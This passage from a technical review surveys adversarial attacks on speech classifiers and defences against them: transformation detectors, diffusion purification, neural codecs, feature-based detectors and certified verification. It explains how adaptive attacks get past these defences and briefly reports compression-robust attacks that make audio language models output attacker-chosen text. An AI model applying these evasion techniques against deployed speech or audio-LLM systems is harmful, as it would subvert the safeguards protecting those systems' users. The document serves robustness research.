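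### Why rounding and randomness can mislead a test

Even an adaptive test can make a weak defence look strong if its optimisation fails. Suppose a front end rounds every feature to the nearest whole number, and the network outputs "yes" if one particular feature is at least 3. In a recording of "no", this feature is 2.45, which rounds to 2. A tiny change doesn't affect the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack leaves the recording unchanged. The defence is still weak, because raising the feature by only 0.1 would make it round to 3 and change the output to "yes".

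If the preprocessing adds random noise, each gradient that the attack computes depends on one random draw, and the next draw may give a gradient in another direction. The attack's steps then partly cancel, and it can stall even though a harmful perturbation exists. A reliable test therefore averages the gradient over many draws.

Randomness also affects what the reported accuracy means. Suppose a random defence classifies an adversarial recording correctly in 60% of runs. If such recordings are tested once each, the reported accuracy is 60%. But an attacker who can play the recording three times has a 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, chance of succeeding at least once.

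### Comparing transcripts before and after a transformation

*WaveGuard* uses the comparison method to protect speech-to-text systems. It tests five transformations:

- Rounding stores each sample in 6 bits, which leaves 64 possible values.
- Resampling lowers the sampling rate from 16 kHz to 6 kHz, which removes everything above 3 kHz, and then interpolates back to 16 kHz.
- Filtering finds the centre of the recording's spectrum and weakens frequencies more than 1.5 times as high or less than a tenth as high.
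- Mel extraction and inversion converts the recording to 80 mel bands and rebuilds a waveform from them.
- Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes each 25 ms stretch of sound with a 20-coefficient filter that models the vocal tract, then passes random noise through the filter to produce new speech.

Each transformation must be strong enough to disrupt the perturbation, but not so strong that it changes the transcripts of clean recordings.

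Mel extraction and inversion is the transformation closest to an ordinary front end. It rebuilds the waveform with the steps described earlier for feature-level attacks. If the rebuilding were perfect, the new recording would have the same mel features as the original, and a classifier using the same bands would give the same answer for both. The defence therefore depends partly on errors in the rebuilding. *WaveGuard* reports that the defence worked with a wide range of band counts and suggests that the estimated phases may be the reason.

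To decide whether a recording is adversarial, the system transcribes it before and after the transformation and computes the character error rate,

CER = (edit distance between the transcripts) / (length of the longer transcript),

where the edit distance is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace. It flags the recording if the rate exceeds a threshold, which is 0.33 for mel inversion on DeepSpeech. For example, one adversarial clip produced "browse to evil dot com", but after mel inversion DeepSpeech returned almost exactly the sentence that the speaker had said.

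The experiments used 100 recordings from Common Voice and an adversarial version of each. The table shows the percentage of clips that the detector classified correctly; guessing would give 50%. The last column shows the peak of the adaptive perturbation relative to the peak of the speech.

| Transformation | Unaware: Carlini and Wagner | Unaware: universal | Adaptive | Level of adaptive perturbation |
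|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 98.5 | 88 | 50.0 | −36.7 dB |
| Resampling | 100 | 88 | 50.0 | −32.7 dB |
| Filtering | 99.5 | 86 | 50.0 | −44.1 dB |
| Mel extraction and inversion | 100 | 92 | 95.5 | −29.4 dB |
| LPC | 100 | 83 | 86.0 | −29.4 dB |

Every transformation works well at detecting the attacks that don't account for the defence. Universal perturbations are harder to detect than targeted attacks because they only garble the transcript. A targeted attack replaces the transcript with an unrelated phrase, which disappears when the attack fails.

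The adaptive attack completely defeated rounding, resampling and filtering, using perturbations that all stayed within the conventional −32 dB limit. Rounding to 64 evenly spaced values puts neighbouring values 1,024 units apart on the 16-bit scale, but the perturbations that defeated it peaked at only 215 units on average. A transformation can therefore fail as a defence even when it is much coarser than the perturbation.

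Mel inversion and LPC were much more effective defences. When the attack could use perturbations at −23.5 dB, the classifier still labelled 84% of the clips correctly with mel inversion and 72.5% with LPC. Accuracy fell to chance only when the perturbations averaged about −15 dB for mel inversion and −17 dB for LPC. At −15 dB, the peak amplitude of the noise is more than a sixth of that of the speech, and about 30 times as high as the attack needed without a defence.

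The LPC result also shows that measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack. The first adaptive attack on LPC used a crude estimate of the gradient, and the detector classified every clip correctly even when the perturbation was louder than the speech. With a more accurate gradient, a perturbation about one seventh as large reduced the same detector's accuracy to chance. A better attack could also lower the figures for mel inversion.

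### Would the comparison protect a keyword spotter?

A keyword spotter outputs a single label instead of a transcript, so the natural version of the rule is to reject a recording whenever f(x) ≠ f(T(x)). This probably protects less than the speech-to-text results suggest. To evade the rule in a speech-to-text system, a targeted attack has to produce the same false phrase, character for character, with and without T. *WaveGuard* gives this as a reason why adaptive attacks are harder on speech-to-text than on image classifiers, where both outputs only need to agree on one label. A keyword spotter resembles an image classifier in this respect.

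False alarms are another obstacle. Suppose one recording in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches every adversarial recording but also rejects 1% of clean ones. It then raises about 100 false alarms for every real attack. A device that people use all day needs a far lower false-alarm rate, and high accuracy on a test set that is half adversarial does not show that a detector can achieve it.

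The comparison also takes time. On an ordinary processor, mel inversion added about 0.57 seconds per recording to DeepSpeech's 2.54 seconds, not counting the second transcription. Running a small keyword spotter twice takes little time, but the mel inversion could easily take longer than the classification.

### Cleaning the waveform with a diffusion model

AudioPure tries to remove the perturbation and was tested directly on speech commands. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, built it around DiffWave, an existing network that generates speech. DiffWave is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a recording by removing a little of the noise at each of 200 steps. AudioPure uses only a few of these steps. It first adds noise to the incoming recording,

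x_n = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · z,

where z is random Gaussian noise and ᾱ is a number slightly below 1 that shrinks as the number of steps n grows. DiffWave then removes the noise again over the same number of steps, by default three. The added noise is meant to drown the perturbation, and the model should restore only what sounds like speech. The classifier and its front end need no retraining.

The added noise is much louder than the perturbation. If DiffWave follows the noise schedule that Wu and colleagues list for their other diffusion model, three steps add noise with an RMS amplitude of about 0.024, where full amplitude is 1. The attack could change each sample by at most 0.002. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.05, the SNR is only about 6 dB, so the diffusion model has to do a lot to restore the speech.

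The tests used the ten digits from Speech Commands and a large image-recognition network with mel spectrograms as input. The table gives accuracy in percent. All the gradient attacks are versions of PGD that backpropagate through the defence, the front end and the network together.

| Defence | Clean | l-infinity, 10 steps | l-infinity, 100 steps | l2, 100 steps | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
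| None | 100 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Averaging nearby samples | 100 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Median of nearby samples | 100 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Lower sampling rate | 99 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Low-pass filter | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Band-pass filter | 99 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 86 | 71 | 65 | 92 |
| AudioPure | 97 | 89 | 84 | 84 | 86 |
| Diffusion on the mel spectrogram | 99 | 92 | 71 | 49 | – |

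The simple transformations give no protection against an adaptive attacker, which agrees with the results on speech-to-text. AudioPure does best under the strong gradient attacks but lowers clean accuracy by three points. Adversarial training does better against the black-box attack, but that attack is weak, since even the undefended network kept 21% accuracy under it.

Wu and colleagues adversarially trained the network only on l-infinity perturbations, which partly explains its lower score under the l2 attack. The l2 limit of 0.253 is the l-infinity limit of 0.002 multiplied by √16,000, so both allow the same total energy, but an l2 attack can concentrate that energy in a few samples. AudioPure is not trained on adversarial examples, and its accuracy was the same under both attacks.

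### Before or after feature extraction?

The last row of the table compares cleaning the features with cleaning the waveform. For this version, Wu and colleagues trained an image diffusion model on mel spectrograms and placed it after the front end. It scores 92% against the 10-step l-infinity attack, compared with 89% for AudioPure, but is 13 points worse than AudioPure after 100 steps and 35 points worse under the l2 attack. Testing with only the 10-step attack would therefore have ranked the two defences in the wrong order.

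Wu and colleagues suggest that the spectrogram does worse because it gives the diffusion model less information than the waveform does. The experiment cannot confirm this because the two diffusion models differ in design, and one was pretrained while the other was trained from scratch for the comparison. Another possible explanation is that the logarithm has already magnified the perturbation in quiet bands before the spectrogram model receives it.

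### How far to trust AudioPure's numbers

Accuracy with AudioPure stopped falling after about 70 attack steps, and averaging the gradient over more random draws barely changed it, so neither a short attack nor the defence's randomness seems to explain the result. Four other networks, including one that takes the waveform as input, kept between 70% and 85% accuracy with the same defence.

Stronger perturbations reduce the benefit. The table below gives accuracy under a 10-step attack for different perturbation limits and numbers of diffusion steps.

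| Largest change per sample | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94 | 89 | 84 | 67 |
| 0.004 | 76 | 86 | 83 | 66 |
| 0.008 | 27 | 85 | 84 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 53 | 69 | 63 |

Louder perturbations take more noise to mask, but too much noise also masks the word. By the estimate above, ten steps would add noise louder than typical speech. The defender has to choose the number of steps without knowing how loud the next attack will be. A longer attack would probably lower all these figures.

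AudioPure did worse on a second dataset, a small Qualcomm collection with four keywords, where accuracy was 91% on clean clips and 61% under a 10-step attack. The main test appears to have used a small or preselected set of clips, because the undefended digit classifier made no errors on clean clips, while even the best published models make some errors on Speech Commands.

Other ways of cleaning the waveform did much worse. Wu and colleagues trained Conv-TasNet, a network that separates mixed sounds, to remove perturbations made in advance. It reached 98% accuracy on clean clips but only 1% under a 70-step adaptive attack, so how well a defence removes known perturbations is a poor guide to its robustness. Further training against adaptive attacks raised accuracy under attack from 1% to 41%.

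*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) still uses AudioPure as the representative diffusion defence. It tests a speaker verification system whose equal error rate rises from 1.25% to 69.35% under attack without a defence. However, running a diffusion model on every second of sound may use too much energy for a keyword spotter that listens all day on a small battery. Wu and colleagues name computing time as the main limitation.

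### Neural codecs

A codec compresses audio for storage or transmission and then reconstructs it. Compression discards detail that listeners hardly notice, which may include a faint perturbation. MP3 and Opus are conventional codecs. Newer neural codecs use one network to turn the sound into a short series of codes and another to turn the codes back into sound.

*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tests three neural codecs as a defence for speech-to-text. Each codec encodes a moment of sound as the nearest vector in a fixed list, called a codebook. A second codebook encodes the error left by the first, a third encodes the error that still remains, and so on. A codec that uses few codebooks distorts the speech, but one that uses many preserves the adversarial perturbation along with the speech.

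The results for the unaware attack confirmed this expectation. Errors were often lowest with an intermediate number of codebooks. The table gives the word error rate, in percent, of the speech-to-text model Whisper on recordings of people reading books. The error rate was 5.3% without an attack or a codec, and random noise with the same limit as the unaware attack did not raise it. Each limit is the largest change allowed to any audio sample when the recording's peak is set to 1.

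| Codec | Unaware attack, limit 0.001 | Standard adaptive attack, limit 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | – |
| MP3 | 19.6 | 59.2 |
| Opus | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| EnCodec (neural) | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| DAC (neural) | 11.1 | 7.0 |
| Mimi (neural) | 8.9 | 7.0 |

The last column gives reason to doubt the near-complete protection that neural codecs appear to give Whisper. For all three neural codecs, an attack designed with knowledge of the defence and allowed changes five times as large did less damage than one designed without that knowledge. The reason is the same as in the rounding example. Choosing the nearest codebook entry is a form of rounding, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the standard attack replaces it with a rough guess. Prescott and colleagues found that the attack had made little progress in raising its own loss.

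They then built an attack with a better approximation of the codec. It caused substantially more errors when the codec used a small or moderate number of codebooks, and the advantage of an intermediate number largely disappeared. They warn that this is still not a worst case, because they used the same attack settings for every codec. The best number of codebooks depended on the attack, so a number chosen by testing against the unaware attack would not necessarily be the best against a stronger one.

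Conventional compression was worse than no defence for wav2vec 2.0, the other speech-to-text model in the study. The unaware attack raised the model's word error rate from 3.9% to 10.1% without a defence, and to about 17% with MP3 or Opus compression. With neural codecs, the rate was between 5% and 6.3%.

Earlier work found that neural codecs almost completely stopped attacks on language models that accept audio. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* reports an attack designed to survive compression. After Opus compression at moderate bitrates, it made three models produce the attacker's chosen text in 85.5% of cases on average. It also worked with codecs not used to design it, with success rates of up to 100% for MP3 and 84% for AAC. A waveform attack designed for the same compression never exceeded 26%. Since that weaker attack was also adaptive, here too a defence that resists one adaptive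 attack may not resist another.

### Detectors built on cepstral features

Detectors that look for traces of a perturbation usually relied on MFCCs, although MFCCs blur the high frequencies where perturbations stand out. *Deep Learning Based Adversarial Examples Detection for Speech Recognition* (Petersen, Lassen and Schiøler, 2019), a master's thesis at Aalborg University, compared five types of features on the same small convolutional network: a full spectrogram, MFCCs, coefficients from gammatone filters, and versions of the last two with the filters in reverse order.

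Nielsen and Tan later used the same adversarial clips. The detector classified half-second blocks of audio, and the table gives its accuracy in percent, averaged over ten training runs.

| Trained on attacks against | Tested on attacks against | Spectrogram | MFCCs | Reversed MFCCs | Gammatone | Reversed gammatone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | DeepSpeech | 93.4 | 96.7 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 98.5 |
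| DeepSpeech | Keyword spotter | 91.7 | 53.8 | 93.2 | 56.5 | 89.8 |
| Keyword spotter | DeepSpeech | 64.7 | 58.0 | 86.9 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Keyword spotter | Keyword spotter | 99.4 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 98.9 | 99.7 |

Every set of features worked when the detector had trained on the same kind of attack. When the attack was new, MFCCs and gammatone coefficients did little better than guessing, while the reversed versions stayed above 85%.

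The spectrogram contains all the information in the other four features, but the detector that used it was the worst at detecting the DeepSpeech attack. More information does not guarantee a better detector, because the network also has to learn from a limited number of examples which parts matter.

Nielsen and Tan set out to challenge MFCCs as the default, and their results, described earlier, give the same ranking as the thesis. The agreement is not independent evidence, because Tan supervised the thesis and both studies used the same clips and nearly the same network. The studies also disagree about how well reversed MFCCs work when the detector is trained on the keyword spotter attack and tested on the DeepSpeech attack. They scored only 0.672 in the later study, but the thesis's accuracy of 86.9% on roughly balanced data would normally go with a much higher score. Nielsen and Tan do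 not explain the difference, so it is unclear how well reversed filters work on new attacks.

Ordinary background noise weakens the detectors considerably. Nielsen and Tan mixed six kinds of noise into the DeepSpeech clips at SNRs from 0 to 20 dB, and trained a separate detector for each combination. Average scores were 0.719 for MFCCs, 0.780 for reversed MFCCs and 0.813 for reversed gammatone coefficients, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 for the same features on clean recordings. At 0 dB, many detectors were close to chance. With kitchen noise, MFCCs instead scored higher than reversed MFCCs, at 0.698 compared with 0.609. Kitchen noise has its energy spread much more evenly over the spectrum than the other noises, so it probably masks the high frequencies that the reversed filters rely on.

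Neither study reports testing its detector against an attacker who knows about it and tries to evade it, so the main question, whether these detectors would catch such an attacker, remains open. Their features are as differentiable as a classifier's, so the feature extraction does not prevent an attacker from optimising against the detector and the classifier together. An attacker may also be able to put the perturbation's energy where the detector has little resolution.

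Another detector compared the transcript of the first part of a recording with the beginning of the full transcript. The two normally match for a clean recording but often differ for an adversarial one. Its developers reported good results against partly informed attackers, but *WaveGuard* reports that a later group fooled it every time with a better adaptive attack.

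## Can robustness be proved through the feature extraction?

Robustness can be proved through the feature extraction, but existing proofs only cover perturbations much quieter than those of successful attacks. A certificate for a recording x is a proof that

g(F(x + v)) = y for every v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct word.

Accuracy under attack gives an upper bound on the share of recordings that are robust, and the share that a verifier certifies gives a lower bound. If an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 recordings and a verifier certifies 50, then between 50% and 70% of the recordings are robust. The other 20 are undecided, because a verifier can fail to certify a recording even when no adversarial example exists.

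### How bounds widen

If each sample of a recording can change independently by at most ε, the allowed recordings form a box. The linear steps of the front end turn the box into another shape with flat sides, but squaring and taking logarithms bend the sides. Describing the resulting shape exactly takes too much computation, so verifiers enclose it in a larger, simpler set. If the network gives the correct answer everywhere in the larger set, this proves the classifier robust to these changes. If the set is too large, the proof can fail even for a robust classifier.

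The simplest enclosure tracks one interval per variable. Suppose a Fourier value has real part a = 3 + s and imaginary part b = 3 − s, where s is the effect of the perturbation and lies between −1 and 1. The power is a² + b² = 18 + 2s².

| | Actual range | Intervals | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 18 to 20 | 8 to 32 | 18 to 20 |
| Logarithm of the power | 2.89 to 3.00 | 2.08 to 3.47 | 2.89 to 3.00 |

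Interval arithmetic bounds a and b separately between 2 and 4, so their squares lie between 4 and 16 and the sum of the squares between 8 and 32. The interval for the logarithm of the sum is 13 times too wide, because the calculation doesn't account for b falling whenever a rises.

Linear bounds keep this relation. Between 2 and 4, the square of a satisfies

6a − 9 ≤ a² ≤ 6a − 8,

and the same holds for b. Adding the two gives a power between 6(a + b) − 18 and 6(a + b) − 16. Since a + b is always 6, the power lies between 18 and 20, which is exactly right.

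### From the samples to the word scores

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, used such bounds in PROVER, a verifier for recurrent networks. They arranged the front end into four stages:

1. Pre-emphasis, windowing and the Fourier transform, with real and imaginary parts kept separate. These steps are linear, so one matrix represents them exactly.
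2. Squaring each value.
3. Adding the squared parts and applying the mel filters, which is linear again.
4. Taking the logarithm.

Only stages 2 and 4 need approximate bounds. For a value z between l and u, these are

(u + l)z − ((u + l)/2)² ≤ z² ≤ (u + l)z − ul

and

ln l + ln(u/l) · (z − l)/(u − l) ≤ ln z ≤ 2z/(u + l) − 1 + ln((u + l)/2).

This front end stops at log-mel features. Adding a cosine transform to get MFCCs would cost no precision, because it is linear.

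The lower bound on the square can be negative, and a negative number has no logarithm. For example, when z is between 1 and 5, the formula gives −3 at z = 1. In such cases, PROVER tilts the line to keep it just above zero. If z can be zero, it uses zero as the lower bound. Quiet bands are therefore hard to certify, because if a perturbation could cancel every frequency in a band, the lower bound on the band's energy is zero and its logarithm has no lower limit.

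The network consists of an ordinary layer followed by two layers of long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries information from frame to frame. An LSTM computes products such as σ(x) · tanh(y), where σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The graph of each product is a curved surface, which PROVER encloses between two planes. To find the lower plane, it samples 100 points on the surface and fits the closest plane that lies below all of them. It then calculates the largest amount by which the plane rises above the surface anywhere, and lowers the plane by that amount.

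To show that the correct word y beats a wrong word j, PROVER needs a lower bound on the difference between their scores, z_y − z_j. It replaces each variable with its linear bound in terms of earlier variables, back through the LSTM and the front end, until only the samples s_i of the perturbed recording remain:

z_y − z_j ≥ d + Σ c_i s_i.

Each s_i lies within ε of the original sample x_i, so the smallest possible value of the right-hand side is

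d + Σ c_i x_i − ε Σ |c_i|.

If this is positive for every wrong word, the recording is certified robust.

The planes that fit each surface best do not necessarily give the best final bound. PROVER therefore computes five candidate planes for each bound and uses gradient descent to find the weighted average that most increases the final score difference. Any weighted average of valid bounds is also valid, so a poor search cannot produce a false proof, although it can make the proof fail. In a small example by Ryou and colleagues, the search raises the lower bound from −0.11 to 0.01, which turns a failed proof into a successful one.

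### What PROVER certified

Ryou and colleagues expressed the limit on the perturbation's peak in decibels relative to the recording's peak, so −100 dB means that the perturbation's peak is at most 1/100,000 of the recording's. They tested only recordings that the network classified correctly.

Their first network recognised ten spoken digits from a small dataset recorded at 8 kHz, with 83.6% accuracy. They tested limits from −90 to −70 dB. Without the search for better averages, PROVER certified 86% of the recordings at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB. At −70 dB, the search roughly doubled the number certified.

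Replacing the linear bounds on the square and the logarithm with intervals, while leaving the rest of the verifier unchanged, lowered the certified share from 86% to 61% at −90 dB and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB. Whether a proof succeeds can therefore depend on how the verifier bounds the front end, even when the classifier is the same.

The Speech Commands network was harder to certify, partly because it distinguishes 35 words. Ryou and colleagues reduced the sampling rate to 8 kHz and used slices of 1,024 samples (128 ms) and only 10 mel bands. The network classified 80% of the recordings correctly, and PROVER certified 75% of those at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. That is about 60% and 37% of all recordings.

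Long slices help because they leave fewer frames, and the bounds loosen with every frame. In a test on handwritten digits, PROVER certified 91% of the images when the network read each one in four slices, but only 63% when it read them in seven. The example front end described earlier has 99 frames, far more than either version of this test.

These limits are extremely low. If a recording's peak reaches full amplitude, −90 dB is about one unit of a 16-bit sample, and −100 dB is a third of a unit, which a 16-bit file cannot store. (Resampled audio need not consist of whole numbers, so this only indicates the scale.)

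### A tighter verifier

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen et al., 2025) improved the bounds on the LSTM's products. Its verifier, DeepPrism, chooses the upper and lower planes together so that the space between them has a small volume and surface area. It also propagates bounds through the square and the logarithm. The table gives the percentage of recordings certified. The last two columns are for a version that divides the area under each surface into 16 rectangles and combines the planes fitted to them.

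| Limit | Speech Commands, PROVER, one pair of planes | Speech Commands, DeepPrism, one pair | Speech Commands, DeepPrism, 16 rectangles | Digits, DeepPrism, 16 rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 dB | 44 | 46 | 67 | 97 |
| −95 dB | 28 | 29 | 52 | 95 |
| −90 dB | 14 | 14 | 30 | 91 |
| −85 dB | 6 | 8 | 23 | 89 |
| −80 dB | 3 | 3 | 6 | 85 |

With one pair of planes, DeepPrism is barely better than PROVER. The 16 rectangles help much more but take 30 to 45 times as long. More planes are not always better in practice. With two triangles instead of 16 rectangles, DeepPrism certified only 31% of the Speech Commands recordings at −100 dB, fewer than with one pair of planes. The search could have chosen that pair, so it probably stopped before finding the best combination, and some of the uncertified recordings may well be robust.

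### Proofs that start at the features

A verifier can avoid the square and the logarithm by placing the box around the features instead of the waveform. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (Pal and Johnson, 2023) does this with star sets. A star set contains every point that can be reached by adding a weighted combination of fixed vectors to a centre, with linear constraints on the weights.

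One of the tested networks distinguishes white, brown and pink noise using two features of the mel spectrum, its centroid and its slope. When both features could change by up to 50% of their mean at every time step, the verifier reported 80.3% of the sequences as robust. This fell to 8.3% when the features could change by up to 90%. Two other networks classify recordings of Japanese vowels using 12 coefficients per time step.

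These results are open to doubt. In the vowel test with an LSTM at the 50% limit, 74.9% of the sequences were robust when all 12 coefficients could change, but only 68.2% were robust when just the first could. The percentage for all 12 should not be higher, because an attacker who can change all 12 can also change only the first. The two tests may have scaled the limit differently.

The printed rule for multiplying two star sets is also wrong. Its matrix dimensions do not match, and the nearest workable reading adds the spreads of both sets around the product of their centres. For two numbers between 1 and 3, this gives products between 2 and 6, when the actual range is 1 to 9. If the software follows this rule, it can miss possible outputs, so its results do not prove robustness.

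Even a correct proof at the feature level omits the feature extraction, whose logarithm can magnify changes to a faint tone up to 100,000 times (for η = 10⁻¹⁰). In the worst case, a guarantee for feature changes up to 0.1 therefore only covers changes up to 10⁻⁶ in the tone's magnitude.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no bounds on individual steps. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the recording, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common word. A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, which can change only a limited share of the votes. If p is a lower bound on the winning word's share and p > ½, the output stays the same for every perturbation with an l2 norm below

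R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The formula holds for any classifier, so the front end can be as complicated as the designer likes. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original classifier, and it is statistical because p is estimated from a sample.

In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested this on the twelve-class Speech Commands task, using a convolutional network with 64 log-mel bands at 16 kHz. They classified 10,000 noisy copies of each clip and allowed a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. The table shows the share of clips that were classified correctly and certified for a radius above zero, and the SNR of a perturbation at the median radius.

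| Noise σ | Correct and certified | Median radius | SNR at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 92.3% | 0.008 | 84.0 dB |
| 0.005 | 92.6% | 0.016 | 78.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 92.7% | 0.032 | 71.9 dB |
| 0.02 | 92.1% | 0.064 | 65.9 dB |

The median radius is limited by the number of copies, not by the classifier. If all 10,000 copies receive the same word, the lower bound on the vote share is

p = 0.001^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.9993,

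which gives R ≈ 3.2σ. Every median in the table equals this maximum. Accuracy also barely fell as σ increased, so stronger noise might have certified louder perturbations.

The same radius can also correspond to different loudness in different datasets. On five-second environmental sounds, the median radius of 0.008 corresponds to 91 dB instead of 84 dB. The reported figures imply that all clips had an RMS of 1, so the 7 dB difference comes entirely from clip length.

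Park and colleagues also added the noise to the log-mel features instead of the waveform. At σ = 0.02, the certified share was 91.6% on Speech Commands, compared with 92.1% for waveform noise, and 68.4% on environmental sounds, compared with 65.5%. These percentages cannot show which method is more robust, because one guarantee covers limited changes to the features and the other covers limited changes to the waveform.

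In another test, they clipped every sample to between −1 and 1 after adding the noise, and the certified share on Speech Commands fell from 92.3% to 80.1% at σ = 0.0025. The speech has an RMS value of 1 and often exceeds this range even without the noise, so the clipping probably lowered the certified share by distorting the speech.

Randomized smoothing suits keyword spotting better than speech-to-text, where the transcripts of the noisy copies rarely match over a whole sentence. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies typically produced 100 different transcripts, so they voted on individual words. Adaptive attacks on this system needed perturbations about ten times larger to produce part of the target sentence, which is evidence of robustness but does not certify it.

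Other recent work certifies systems that identify speakers or detect fake voices. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, applied smoothing to several speaker recognition models. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) tested a fake-voice detector on random samples of filters, time stretching and background noise. It found strong robustness to low-pass and high-pass filters, but a guarantee based on random transformations does not rule out a rare transformation that fools the detector, and an attacker could search for one.

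### Certified levels and successful attacks

The perturbation limits for PROVER and DeepPrism use the same peak-based measure as many attack papers. Vadillo and Santana's universal perturbations averaged below −40 dB on spoken words and fooled the target model on nearly half the test clips. At −80 dB, where the peak is a hundredth of that at −40 dB, DeepPrism certified only 6% of the Speech Commands recordings.

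SNR is defined the same way in the smoothing experiment as in Hwang's attack at 45 dB. The highest median certified level is 65.9 dB, which means a perturbation 21 dB quieter than the attack's, or about one eleventh of its amplitude. Both comparisons are between different networks, so neither gap shows how far apart the attack and certified levels are for a single classifier.

Comparing smoothing with DeepPrism requires converting the l2 radius into a peak limit. A radius R covers every perturbation whose samples all stay within R / √n. For R = 0.064 and n = 16,000 samples, this limit is about 0.0005. If the peak of a clip is eight times its RMS value, the limit is about −84 dB relative to the peak. At least half the clips that count towards the median reach this level, while DeepPrism certified 23% at −85 dB. Smoothing therefore certified more clips at a similar level, but its task was easier,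 with 12 classes instead of 35, and it requires thousands of classifications per clip.
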